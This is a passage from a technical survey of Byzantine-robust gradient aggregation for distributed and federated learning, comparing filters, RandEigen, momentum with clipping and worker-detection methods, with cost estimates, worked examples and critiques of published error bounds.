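2. For the current weights, let hᵢ be the weighted average of row i of H, and let h be the weighted average of the hᵢ. The inner product of two gradients measured from the weighted mean is then Kᵢⱼ = Hᵢⱼ − hᵢ − hⱼ + h.
3. Form the matrix B with entries √(qᵢqⱼ)Kᵢⱼ, and find its largest eigenvalue λ and the corresponding unit eigenvector z. This takes about m³ operations.
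4. The outlier scores are sᵢ = λzᵢ²/qᵢ. Update the weights and return to the second step.

To see why this works, let Y be the matrix whose rows are the vectors √qᵢ(gᵢ − μ). Then Σ = YᵀY and B = YYᵀ, so they have the same nonzero eigenvalues. The direction of largest variance is v = Yᵀz/√λ, which gives Yv = √λz. Row i of this equation is √qᵢ(gᵢ − μ) · v = √λzᵢ, and squaring it gives the score.

In the ten-gradient example, the corrupted gradient (0, 6) has an inner product of 36 with itself. Its weighted average inner product with all ten gradients is 7.2, and h is 1.44. The second step gives 36 − 2 × 7.2 + 1.44 = 23.04, the same outlier score as before. (In general a score also needs the third and fourth steps, but here the gradient differs from the mean only in the vertical direction.)

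The filter takes about m²d/2 operations for the inner products, plus m³ for each of at most 2εm steps. With 100 workers and ε = 0.1, the 20 steps together take about 20 million operations, which is negligible next to the inner products. At the end, the server computes one weighted mean of the full gradients, which takes another md operations.

No-regret reweighting benefits even more, because its limit on rounds also falls. The limit of 160d rounds comes from bounding the total variance of the honest gradients by d times their largest directional variance. But m gradients can vary in at most m directions, so the total variance is also at most m times that largest variance. Pruning can therefore use a smaller ball, and the same proof gives at most 160m rounds. For 100 workers this is 16,000 rounds, whatever the size of the model, and the small eigendecompositions take about 1.6 × 10¹⁰ operations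 in total.

The table compares the resources the estimators need for 100 workers, a billion parameters and ε = 0.1. The rows for the power method assume 30 repeats per direction. The published formulas omit constants.

| Method | Operations for one average |
|---|---|
| Plain average | 10¹¹ |
| Filter, published formula | 10³⁰ |
| No-regret, published formula | 10³⁶ |
| Filter, power method | 10¹⁴ |
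| No-regret, power method and 160d rounds | 10²⁴ |
| Filter or no-regret, inner products | 5 × 10¹² |

A processor that performs 10¹³ operations per second would need about half a second for the last row, plus the time to read the gradients from memory. Both methods are therefore practical for a model of modern size if the number of workers is modest.

However, the shortcut helps most when there are few workers, which is also when the guarantees are weakest. With 100 workers and a billion parameters, the server needs little computation to find the robust average, but the guarantee on its accuracy is weak because the sampling term far exceeds the corruption term.

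### Cutting the gradient into pieces

The usual way to save time is to cut the gradient into pieces of C coordinates and treat each piece separately, as Zhu and colleagues also did in their tests. Each piece then needs only a C × C covariance matrix. Lee and colleagues give the total computation as order mdC². On their image classifier, one average took 35 seconds with pieces of 1,000 coordinates and 263 seconds with pieces of 5,000, about 7.5 times as long. The formula predicts an increase of 25 times.

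The saving comes with a larger error. If each of K pieces has an error E, the whole gradient has an error of √K · E, because the squares of the errors add up. With pieces of 1,000 parameters, the total error is about 32 times the error of one piece for a model with a million parameters, and 1,000 times for a model with a billion. The same corrupted workers can attack all the pieces at once, just as they can shift every coordinate of a coordinate-wise median. That median is the extreme case with one coordinate per piece, where the factor is √d.

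The accuracy lost by filtering the gradient in K pieces rather than whole depends on how the honest gradients vary. Let λₖ be their largest variance within piece k and λ their largest variance overall. The filter's error bound is proportional to √λ for the whole gradient and to √(λ₁ + … + λ_K) for the pieces combined. With independent coordinates of equal variance and many workers, every λₖ equals λ, so the bound for the pieces is √K times larger, which is the most it can be.

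The loss is smaller with few workers. For example, 80 honest gradients vary in at most 79 directions, so their total variance is at most 79λ. The sum of the λₖ cannot exceed the total variance, so the loss is at most a factor of √79, or about 9, for any number of pieces. For a million independent Gaussian coordinates in pieces of 1,000, the loss is only a factor of about 1.3, mainly because the bound for the whole gradient is already poor with so few workers.

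These smaller losses require a separate threshold for each piece, matched to that piece's variance. Zhu and colleagues used the same variance bound for all pieces, so where the honest gradients varied little, the corrupted workers could deviate more than a matched threshold would have allowed.

According to Zhu and colleagues, splitting increases the sample complexity, the amount of data needed, by a factor of √K. But the corruption term does not shrink as workers are added, so more data cannot make up for the accuracy lost by splitting. Researchers have demonstrated attacks that exploit this weakness.

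With few workers, the filter's problem also doesn't need to be split into pieces. The inner product of two gradients is the sum of the inner products of their pieces, so a server with little memory can load one piece of every gradient at a time, add its contribution to H, and run a single filter on the whole gradient once H is complete. This gives the same result as holding all the gradients in memory.

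### Near-linear algorithms

The inner products take m/2 times as much computation as a plain average, which becomes a lot with many thousands of workers. Two earlier algorithms run in time close to md, the size of the input, for any number of workers.

Cheng and colleagues start from a guess ν for the true mean and look for capped weights that minimise the largest eigenvalue of

w₁(g₁ − ν)(g₁ − ν)ᵀ + … + wₘ(gₘ − ν)(gₘ − ν)ᵀ.

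The largest eigenvalue of the ordinary covariance matrix is not convex in the weights, because the matrix measures distances from the weighted mean, which moves when the weights change. Measuring distances from a fixed point ν instead turns the problem into a semidefinite program, a type of convex optimisation problem over matrices, for which fast approximate solvers exist.

The guess ν does not have to be accurate. If the minimum is small, the minimizing weights give an accurate mean, even when ν is less accurate. If the minimum is large, ν is far from the true mean, and the solver's dual solution, which proves that the minimum is large, shows which way to move ν. Each new guess is closer to the true mean by a constant factor, so solving a few programs is enough.

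The resulting error is of order σ√ε for ε below 1/3, given enough workers. The running time is of order md, multiplied by logarithms and a power of 1/ε. *Quantum Entropy Scoring for Fast Robust Mean Estimation and Improved Outlier Detection* (Dong, Hopkins and Li, 2019) gives this last factor as 1/ε⁶, which is a million for ε = 0.1.

Dong and colleagues removed the factor of 1/ε⁶ with quantum entropy scoring, which examines all directions at once, while the filter examines one per step. A direction with variance λⱼ gets a weight proportional to exp(αλⱼ), and a gradient's score is the weighted average of its squared distances from the mean along all d directions. With α = 0 the score is the squared distance from the mean divided by d, and as α grows it approaches the filter's outlier score.

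The effect is visible in the variant of the ten-gradient example with corrupted gradients at (0, 6) and (5, 0), where the filter needed two steps. In the first step, the filter gives (5, 0) a score of 3.2, not much above the highest honest score of 2.0. Quantum entropy scoring with α = 1 gives it 6.6, while no honest gradient scores above 1.7. The gradient at (0, 6) still has the highest score, 21.9, so both corrupted gradients stand out in the same step.

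Computing these scores exactly would again require a d × d matrix, so Dong and colleagues approximate them to within 1% by projecting the gradients onto a few random directions. Their algorithm takes about md time for every ε, up to logarithmic factors, and its error is of order σ√ε plus the sampling term.

These algorithms have more theoretical than practical support. Dong and colleagues call the solvers for semidefinite programs "not yet practical". They tested their own outlier scores on data with 1,024 dimensions, and a faster approximate version on data with 8,192, but did not train a model with either.

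### RandEigen

RandEigen, which Lee and colleagues presented at the CCS security conference in 2025, is a randomised filter built for neural networks. It differs from the standard filter mainly in that it looks for the direction of largest variance among shortened gradients and replaces the variance threshold with a convergence check.

1. Multiply every gradient by the same random matrix, which shortens it from d numbers to k = 100 ln d. With high probability, this changes the distances between gradients by only about 10%.
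2. Use the power method to find the direction of largest variance among the shortened gradients, and the variance λ along it.
3. Stop if λ has changed by less than one part in 100,000 since the last round, if no more than (1 − 5ε)m workers remain, or after 2εm rounds.
4. Remove each worker with a probability equal to its distance from the mean along this direction, divided by the largest such distance. Then return to the second step.

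At the end, the server averages the full-length gradients of the remaining workers. The server needs to know ε but not the variance of the honest gradients. The convergence check relies on λ falling while the server removes corrupted workers and settling once mostly honest ones remain.

### RandEigen's guarantee

Lee and colleagues describe RandEigen as the first robust aggregation rule with both near-linear running time and a near-optimal error bound, but neither part of this description is well supported.

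The algorithms of Cheng and colleagues and of Dong and colleagues had both properties six years earlier, but the RandEigen paper cites neither. It does cite Hopkins and colleagues, who describe a near-linear version of their own method, and it builds on code by Zhu and colleagues, who refer to both earlier algorithms.

The error bound is also much weaker than "near-optimal" suggests. Lee and colleagues prove that, when the corrupted fraction ε is at most 1/12, the expected error is at most √20 · (2/ε + 2) times the standard deviation of the honest gradients in the direction where they vary most. The multiplier does not depend on d, but it grows as ε shrinks.

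| Corrupted fraction ε | RandEigen's error bound | Filter's error bound |
|---|---|---|
| 1/12 | 116σ | 0.81σ |
| 0.01 | 903σ | 0.25σ |

A coordinate-wise median can have an error of σ√(εd). At ε = 0.01, this exceeds RandEigen's bound only for models with more than about 80 million parameters. RandEigen's bound is near-optimal only in the sense that it is a constant multiple of σ when ε is fixed. Its true error may be far smaller, since the algorithm is close to the standard filter.

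The proof for the convergence check also has a gap. It shows that λ decreases on average while the corrupted workers still shift the mean too far, and this is taken to mean that λ cannot have converged. But λ could still barely change in a single run, and the server would then stop too early.

The opposite problem seems more likely in practice. Every round removes at least one worker, which with 100 workers will usually change λ by much more than one part in 100,000, so the loop may continue after all the corrupted workers have been removed. At ε = 1/12, the second stopping condition prevents serious damage by ending the loop when 58 of 100 workers remain. But at ε = 0.2, (1 − 5ε)m is zero, so the condition gives no protection.

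In the ten-gradient example, the first round always removes the corrupted pair, along with two honest workers on average. If all eight honest workers remain, λ falls from 6.16 to 0.5. This does not count as convergence, so the server runs a second round, which removes at least four honest workers. The theory doesn't cover this example, because ε is 0.2, but Lee and colleagues use the same corrupted fraction in their main experiments.

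The combination of near-linear running time with a stopping rule that needs no variance bound is new, as are the tests on neural networks. By contrast, the loop of Dong and colleagues stops when the largest variance falls below a multiple of a known bound. The filter by Allouah and colleagues from the same year also works without such a bound. Because it stores the mean with the lowest variance, it avoids the problem of removing too many workers.

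### Tests of RandEigen

Lee and colleagues trained image classifiers with about 260,000 parameters using 100 workers. Using 20 workers, they also fine-tuned BERT, a language model with about 130 million parameters, to judge whether a text was positive or negative. They compared RandEigen with the filter and no-regret reweighting, running the latter two on pieces of 1,000 coordinates. They count ten attacks, apparently including one twice because they ran it on both images and text.

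The table gives the accuracy of the trained models. In the rows with an attack, a fifth of the workers were corrupted. The adaptive attack is designed to defeat filters and similar rules.

| Test | Plain average | Filter in pieces | No-regret in pieces | RandEigen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, no attack | 94.5% | 93.0% | 93.5% | 94.5% |
| MNIST, trimmed-mean attack | 14.7% | 94.1% | 93.8% | 94.1% |
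| MNIST, adaptive attack | 10.0% | 9.8% | 10.0% | 93.4% |
| BERT, no attack | 94.5% | 92.9% | 93.7% | 92.5% |
| BERT, adaptive attack | 44.8% | 43.7% | 47.1% | 92.7% |

Without an attack, RandEigen lowered accuracy by at most two percentage points. Under the attacks not designed against filters, the three robust rules performed about equally well. RandEigen also worked in ordinary training on a single data set, where it reduced the success rate of two data-poisoning attacks from about 90% to below 5%. The results stayed similar up to ε = 0.33 and then got worse.

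The large difference under the adaptive attack does not show that RandEigen can resist every such attack. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that the attack they tested is tuned to sharp thresholds, which RandEigen does not have. An attacker who knew about the convergence check might do better. Unlike the other two rules, RandEigen uses neither pieces nor a fixed threshold, so the test doesn't show which of these two differences protected the model.

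The speed comparison needs similar caution. On MNIST without an attack, RandEigen took 2.5 seconds per average, the filter took 37.7 seconds, and the plain average took less than 0.01 seconds. Lee and colleagues report a speed-up over the filter of about 15 times at 1,000 dimensions and more than 300 times above 8,000, where the dimension is the length of the filter's pieces. The filter computed a full covariance matrix for each piece, so much of the speed-up reflects a slow implementation of the filter.

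For the numbers of workers in these tests, computing exact inner products would take fewer operations than RandEigen. For the image classifier, RandEigen shortens each gradient to about 1,250 numbers, more than ten times the number of workers. Computing these shortened gradients takes about 25 times as many multiplications as computing H, the matrix of exact inner products. The random projection saves work only when the number of workers is well above k, the length of a shortened gradient, which is about 2,100 for a model with a billion parameters.

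The running times for BERT are not reliable evidence about larger models. BERT has about 500 times as many parameters as the MNIST classifier and was trained with a fifth as many workers, so one average should take about 100 times as long. But the paper gives 37.68 seconds for the filter without an attack on both models, and several other times are also identical. RandEigen takes 1.6 seconds on BERT, which is less than it takes on MNIST.

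### The cost of a GAN

Zhu and colleagues do not estimate the total computation for the GAN estimator, because the theory does not determine how many training steps it needs. For a discriminator with k hidden units, one pass over the received gradients takes about kmd multiplications. Including the artificial samples and the training updates, each step takes a small constant multiple of that. The discriminator needs no d × d matrix.

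With 20 hidden units and 100 workers, a pass over the received gradients alone takes about two-fifths as much computation as all the inner products for the filter. A GAN therefore needs more computation than the filter if it trains for more than a few passes, and it usually trains for many. The server must also keep the variance of the candidate distribution below the bound, which takes further computation.

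Memory is another obstacle, because each hidden unit in the discriminator has one weight for every coordinate of the gradient. For a model with a billion parameters, a discriminator with 20 hidden units would have 20 billion weights, 20 times as many as the model the server is training. The generator must also produce artificial gradients with a billion entries.

Zhu and colleagues measured the GAN's speed advantage on pieces of only 100 coordinates, where the discriminator is tiny. A model with a billion parameters would have ten million such pieces, and equal errors on each would combine into a total error about 3,200 times that of one piece. Longer pieces would reduce this factor but require more workers, because the GAN's guarantee holds only when there are many more workers than coordinates in a piece.

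## When honest workers differ, and when past rounds can help

The guarantees so far assume that all honest workers draw their data from one distribution, so their gradients differ only by chance and get closer as n grows. Federated learning often violates this assumption, since phones hold different people's messages and hospitals treat different patients. Let Fᵢ be the expected loss on worker i's data distribution, and let F be the average of Fᵢ over the honest workers. The gradients of the Fᵢ can differ even if every worker has unlimited data.

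Suppose these gradients have variance at most ω² between workers in any direction. The gradients the server receives then have variance up to σ²/n + ω², and the filter's corruption term is of order √(ε(σ²/n + ω²)). The table uses ε = 0.1 and σ = 1 and omits constants.

| Data points per worker | Same distribution (ω = 0) | Different distributions (ω = 0.2) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.316 | 0.322 |
| 25 | 0.063 | 0.089 |
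| 100 | 0.032 | 0.071 |
| 10,000 | 0.003 | 0.063 |

### An honest minority

The filter's proof still holds when honest workers have different data, because it depends only on the size of the variance among honest gradients, not its cause. But these differences increase the variance, and the server has to set its threshold to account for that, or the filter can discard honest workers whose data are unusual.

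In the earlier example of ten gradients in the plane, the two workers at (0, 6) could instead be honest and hold rare data. The right answer would then be the plain average, (0, 1.2). The filter with a threshold of 2.22 removes the pair and returns (0, 0.057), an error of 1.14. The filter that needs no variance bound also removes the pair. The two workers' data will probably stay unusual, so filtering may remove their gradients round after round, and the model would then learn nothing from them.

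No rule can avoid this problem, because the server receives the same ten vectors whether the pair is honest or corrupted. The correct answers in the two cases are 1.2 apart, so every rule is off by at least 0.6 in one of them. The server could keep the pair by raising the threshold to 27.4, the value for an honest variance of 6.16. But a corrupted pair could then send (0, 12.9) and shift the average by 2.6.

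### Robust training as descent with inexact gradients

Gaucher, Dieuleveut and Hendrikx (2026), in *From Inexact Gradients to Byzantine Robustness*, analyse training with differing workers by treating the output of a robust rule as a gradient with a bounded error. Optimisation theory already has many results for such inexact gradients. They assume that, at every model w, the average of ‖∇Fᵢ(w) − ∇F(w)‖² over the honest workers is at most

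G² + B²‖∇F(w)‖².

In their analysis, Fᵢ is the loss on the data that worker i actually holds, so G² and B² also include differences due to chance. G² limits the differences that remain at the best model, where the average gradient is zero, and B² allows larger differences elsewhere.

Let ν be the largest possible ratio between a rule's squared error and the total variance of the honest gradients. The squared error of each update is then at most νG² + νB²‖∇F(w)‖². The second part fades as training approaches the best model, provided νB² is below 1. The first part remains. If F is strongly convex with constant λ, the loss after many rounds exceeds its minimum by at most

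νG²/(λ(1 − νB²)).

Every rule has a ν of at least ε/(1 − 2ε), the lower bound from the opening section. Substituting this value gives εG²/(λ(1 − (2 + B²)ε)), which is exactly eight times a lower bound that Gaucher and colleagues quote for any algorithm. The analysis is therefore tight up to a constant factor when the rule's ν is close to the best possible.

By the same formula, differences between workers lower the breakdown point. At ε = 1/(2 + B²), the best possible νB² reaches 1, so the error can be as large as the gradient and cancel it. The breakdown point is 1/2 for B² = 0, 1/3 for B² = 1 and 1/10 for B² = 8. In the paper's experiments with logistic regression on MNIST, training also failed at a smaller corrupted fraction when the workers' data differed more.

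Faster methods tolerate even less corruption. Gaucher and colleagues' accelerated method needs a number of rounds proportional to √(L/λ) instead of L/λ, where L is the smoothness constant. For L/λ = 100, that is of order 10 rounds instead of 100. But the corrupted fraction it tolerates in the worst case falls from order 1/100 to order 1/1,000.

### The dimension hidden in the total variance

G² is a total variance, so it can grow with the number of parameters, d. If all workers share one distribution, G² can be as large as dσ²/n, and the bound on the excess loss grows in proportion to d. The matching lower bound does not show this growth because its worst cases have only one parameter.

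Gaucher and colleagues therefore also consider the ratio of a rule's squared error to the largest directional variance. For the filter of Allouah and colleagues, this ratio is of order ε/(1 − 2ε) in any dimension. If the curvatures of any two honest workers' losses also differ by a bounded amount, the remaining error depends on how much the honest gradients at the best model vary in a single direction.

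The stated improvement is up to √d, but the argument for it compares the largest directional variance with the Frobenius norm of the covariance matrix, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The total variance can be larger than the Frobenius norm, up to d times the largest directional variance. The bound on the squared error can therefore improve by a factor of d, and the bound on the error by √d.

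The size of the gain depends on how the workers differ. If their gradients have a variance of 0.04 in each of 1,000 independent directions, the total variance is 40 and the error bound improves by a factor of about 32. If they differ because a minority holds another kind of data, most of the variance lies in one direction. With the honest minority at (0, 6), the total variance is 6.56 and the largest directional variance is 6.16, so the bound barely improves.

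### Several local steps per round

*Byzantine-Resilient SGD in High Dimensions on Heterogeneous Data* (Data and Diggavi, 2020) applies a filter to gradients from workers whose data differ. Each worker sends one gradient per round, computed from a random part of its data. The guarantee holds when up to 1/4 of the workers are corrupted. *Byzantine-Resilient High-Dimensional Federated Learning* (Data and Diggavi, 2020) extends the analysis to workers that take H training steps on their own before reporting.

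Local steps reduce communication, but they let the workers' models drift apart, which can shift the result even when every worker is honest. Suppose two honest workers have losses w²/2 and 2(w − 1)². Their average loss is smallest at w = 0.8. If both take gradient steps of size 0.1 and the server averages their models after every step, training converges to 0.8. With five local steps per round it converges to 0.69, and with twenty to 0.53, close to 0.5, the midpoint between the workers' own best models.

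Data and Diggavi assume that every honest worker's gradient lies within κ of the average gradient at every model. The server picks K workers per round, fewer than a quarter of them corrupted, and each worker averages b data points per step. Let V² bound the total variance of one data point's gradient. Up to constants, the squared error that remains after a long run is

H · (V²/b) · (1 + d/K) · (ε + ε′)/ε′ + Hκ²,

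where ε′ is any positive number that keeps ε + ε′ within the limit of a quarter. Both terms grow in proportion to H. The first comes from the random choice of data points and disappears if each worker uses all its data in every step. The second comes from the differences between workers.

This bound loses much of the filter's advantage. Neither term vanishes when ε is zero, so having fewer corrupted workers hardly improves it. The bound can also grow with the dimension d again, because V² can be d times the largest directional variance, the factor d/K adds more, and κ is a full distance rather than a spread along one direction. Data and Diggavi show that, for gradients with light tails, κ is at most the true difference between workers plus a term of order √(d log(nd)/n), and more data shrinks only the second term.

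The guaranteed speed depends on the number of rounds, which is T/H when workers take T local steps in total and H per round. The theorem therefore guarantees no more progress from a round of H local steps than from a round of one. The actual loss of speed is probably smaller in many cases. In the main test by Zhu and colleagues, workers took roughly 300 local steps per round and the filter still worked well, although those workers held similar data.

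### Averaging over past rounds

The rules so far treat each round separately. In *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization* (2020), Karimireddy, He and Jaggi argue for using earlier rounds and combine a simple aggregation rule with worker momentum. With momentum, each worker sends a running average uᵢ of its gradients, which it updates every round to βuᵢ + (1 − β)gᵢ for some β just below 1.

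If the noise in successive gradients is independent, the running average has only (1 − β)/(1 + β) of the variance of one gradient. For β = 0.99 this is 1/199, so the honest workers' scatter along each direction falls from σ to 0.07σ. Suppose the corrupted workers always send vectors displaced from the true gradient by σ in the same direction. In a single round they look like honest workers, but the error they cause accumulates over the run. Their running averages stay about σ from the true gradient, which is now 14 times the honest scatter, so they would have to send vectors much closer to the true gradient to avoid detection.

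The aggregation rule is centred clipping. The server starts from a guess v, shortens any difference gᵢ − v longer than a limit τ to length τ, and then adds the average of all the differences to v. It may repeat this a few times. In the original ten-gradient example, with v = (0, 0) and τ = 1, one pass gives an error of 0.2 and many passes lead to an error of 0.35, however far away the corrupted pair is. Each pass takes only about md operations.

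Karimireddy and colleagues report that clipping with momentum consistently outperformed all the baselines they tested. Even without momentum, accuracy stayed good with clipping limits of 0.1, 10 and 1,000. This stability can't hold against every attack, because a very high limit turns the rule into the plain average, as Gaucher and colleagues note. They also object that the limit in the theoretical guarantee depends on the variance of the honest gradients, which the server does not have. Their version instead sets the limit from the distances between the gradients and the current guess.

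### Why the vanishing error does not contradict the lower bound

According to Zhu and colleagues, the momentum method's guaranteed error falls in proportion to √(dσ²/T) over T rounds. This is an advantage over the filter, whose bound stops improving at a fixed level. The result also seems to contradict their lower bound of order σ√(ε/n + d/(mn)), which does not depend on T. They attribute the difference to two assumptions.

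First, the momentum analysis assumes that gradients in different rounds are independent, as they would be if each worker collected fresh data every round. A worker that uses n new points per round has seen nT points after T rounds, and replacing n by nT in the lower bound gives a limit that also shrinks to zero as T grows. With ε = 0.1 and σ = 1, a worker with 100 fixed data points has a corruption term of about 0.03 no matter how many rounds are run, while one that receives a new point in each of 10,000 rounds could reach about 0.003. With independent gradients, the analysis also doesn't need a guarantee that holds for all models at once.

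Second, the set of corrupted workers must stay the same. If two of ten workers are corrupted in each round and the attacker can choose a new pair every time, all ten may have sent false gradients after five rounds, leaving no worker with a clean history. The server must also know which vectors came from the same worker. Gaucher and colleagues note that this is necessary for an optimal error when workers send fresh random gradients.

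Momentum therefore averages out noise that changes from round to round, but not differences that persist, such as the sampling error in a fixed data set or the gap ω between workers with different kinds of data. It also leaves the dimension factor d in the rate.

### A small clean data set at the server

The breakdown point of 1/2 applies to servers that have only the workers' vectors. *High Dimensional Distributed Gradient Descent with Arbitrary Number of Byzantine Attackers* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives the server N clean data points that the attacker has not seen. The workers' honest data and the clean data must come from the same distribution. Statisticians call this problem semi-verified mean estimation.

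1. The server discards gradients of extreme length and finds the p directions in which the rest vary most.
2. If the variance exceeds a threshold in all p directions, the server scores each gradient by its squared distance from the mean within these directions, after rescaling them to variance 1. It removes each gradient with a probability proportional to its score and starts again.
3. Otherwise, the server takes the components of the mean in these p directions from its clean data, and all other components from the average of the remaining gradients.

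A few directions are enough because the attackers can form only a few groups as large as the honest one. If 80% of the workers are corrupted, they can form at most four groups that imitate the honest 20%. The five group means then differ in at most four directions, and the clean data are needed only to find the correct values along those directions.

With enough workers, at least of order d/(1 − ε), the error is of order

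σ/√(1 − ε) · (1/√N + 1/√((1 − ε)n))

against an attacker who chooses which workers to corrupt after seeing their gradients. For ε = 0.8, N = 50 and n = 100, this is 0.8σ in any dimension. The clean data alone would give an error of about 14σ for 10,000 parameters.

Liu and colleagues prove a lower bound of the same order and call their rate optimal, but it can't be optimal when few workers are corrupted. At ε = 0.01 the stated lower bound is above 0.35σ/√n, but with unlimited workers the ordinary filter guarantees 0.25σ/√n without any clean data. The method is useful mainly when nearly half or more of the workers are corrupted.

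The tests used 500 workers and 50 clean points to train linear regressions with up to 100 parameters and a small neural network on MNIST. In the regressions with 400 corrupted workers, the method matched other methods that use clean data at 20 parameters, beat them at 50, and beat them more clearly at 100. On MNIST with 100 corrupted workers, its advantage over them was slight. The corrupted workers sent only random noise or gradients with the sign reversed.

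The experiments also don't meet the theorem's conditions. The theorem requires p to be above 40 for 400 corrupted workers and above 10 for 100, but Liu and colleagues used 5 and 2 in the regressions. For the neural network, which has about 25,000 parameters, the theorem would require more than 100,000 workers. The good results suggest that these requirements are stricter than necessary, at least against simple attacks.

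Clean data could also resolve the case of the honest minority if the server's sample represented all the workers' populations in the right proportions. The theorem does not cover that case, and such a sample may be hard to collect when the workers' data are private.

### Identifying the corrupted workers

Robust rules limit the damage in each round without identifying which workers caused it. Zhang, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Exact Convergence in Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Learning*, instead try to find the corrupted workers and disconnect them. Their setting has no server, and each worker exchanges models only with its neighbours in a network.

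The workers first train for a while with an existing robust method. Each then takes data it has set aside, splits them into two random halves and sends its neighbours one gradient from each half, g⁽¹⁾ and g⁽²⁾. A worker combines the first gradients of its neighbours into a robust mean ĝ, for which it can use a filter, and gives each neighbour the score

S = (g⁽¹⁾ − ĝ)ᵀ Ω (g⁽²⁾ − ĝ),

where Ω is a matrix that sets the scale. The two halves of an honest neighbour's data deviate from the mean independently, so its score is about equally likely to be positive or negative. A corrupted neighbour deviates in the same direction both times, which gives a large positive score.

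A worker can use the negative scores to set the cutoff. If one neighbour scores below −2 and ten score above 2, about one of those ten is probably honest. A worker that accepts a false-discovery rate of 10% can therefore cut its links to all ten. It doesn't need a formula for the distribution of the scores, and such a formula would be unreliable in high dimension.

Zhang and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the procedure finds every corrupted neighbour and keeps the share of honest workers among those removed close to the chosen rate. Ordinary decentralised training on the remaining network then converges at a rate of order 1/√(hT), the same order as without an attack, where h is the number of honest workers and T the number of steps. The result also covers non-convex losses. The model approaches a stationary point of the honest workers' loss, with no remaining error from corruption.

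The result depends on assumptions that exclude the hardest attacks. More than half of the workers must be honest, and the honest workers must remain connected. Each corrupted worker must draw its data from a fixed false distribution, and its gradient must differ from the honest one by more than the noise. The lower bound for fixed data sets relies on attackers who violate this last condition by looking exactly like honest workers. Detection also happens only once, so a worker that behaves well until then and attacks afterwards would not be caught.

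The honest workers must also share one distribution. Splitting the data helps tell chance differences from lasting ones, but it can't show whether an unusual worker is honest or corrupted. For example, two honest workers at (0, 6) would each send nearly the same vector from both halves of their data. With ĝ near (0, 0) and no rescaling, each would score about 36 and lose its links to the others.
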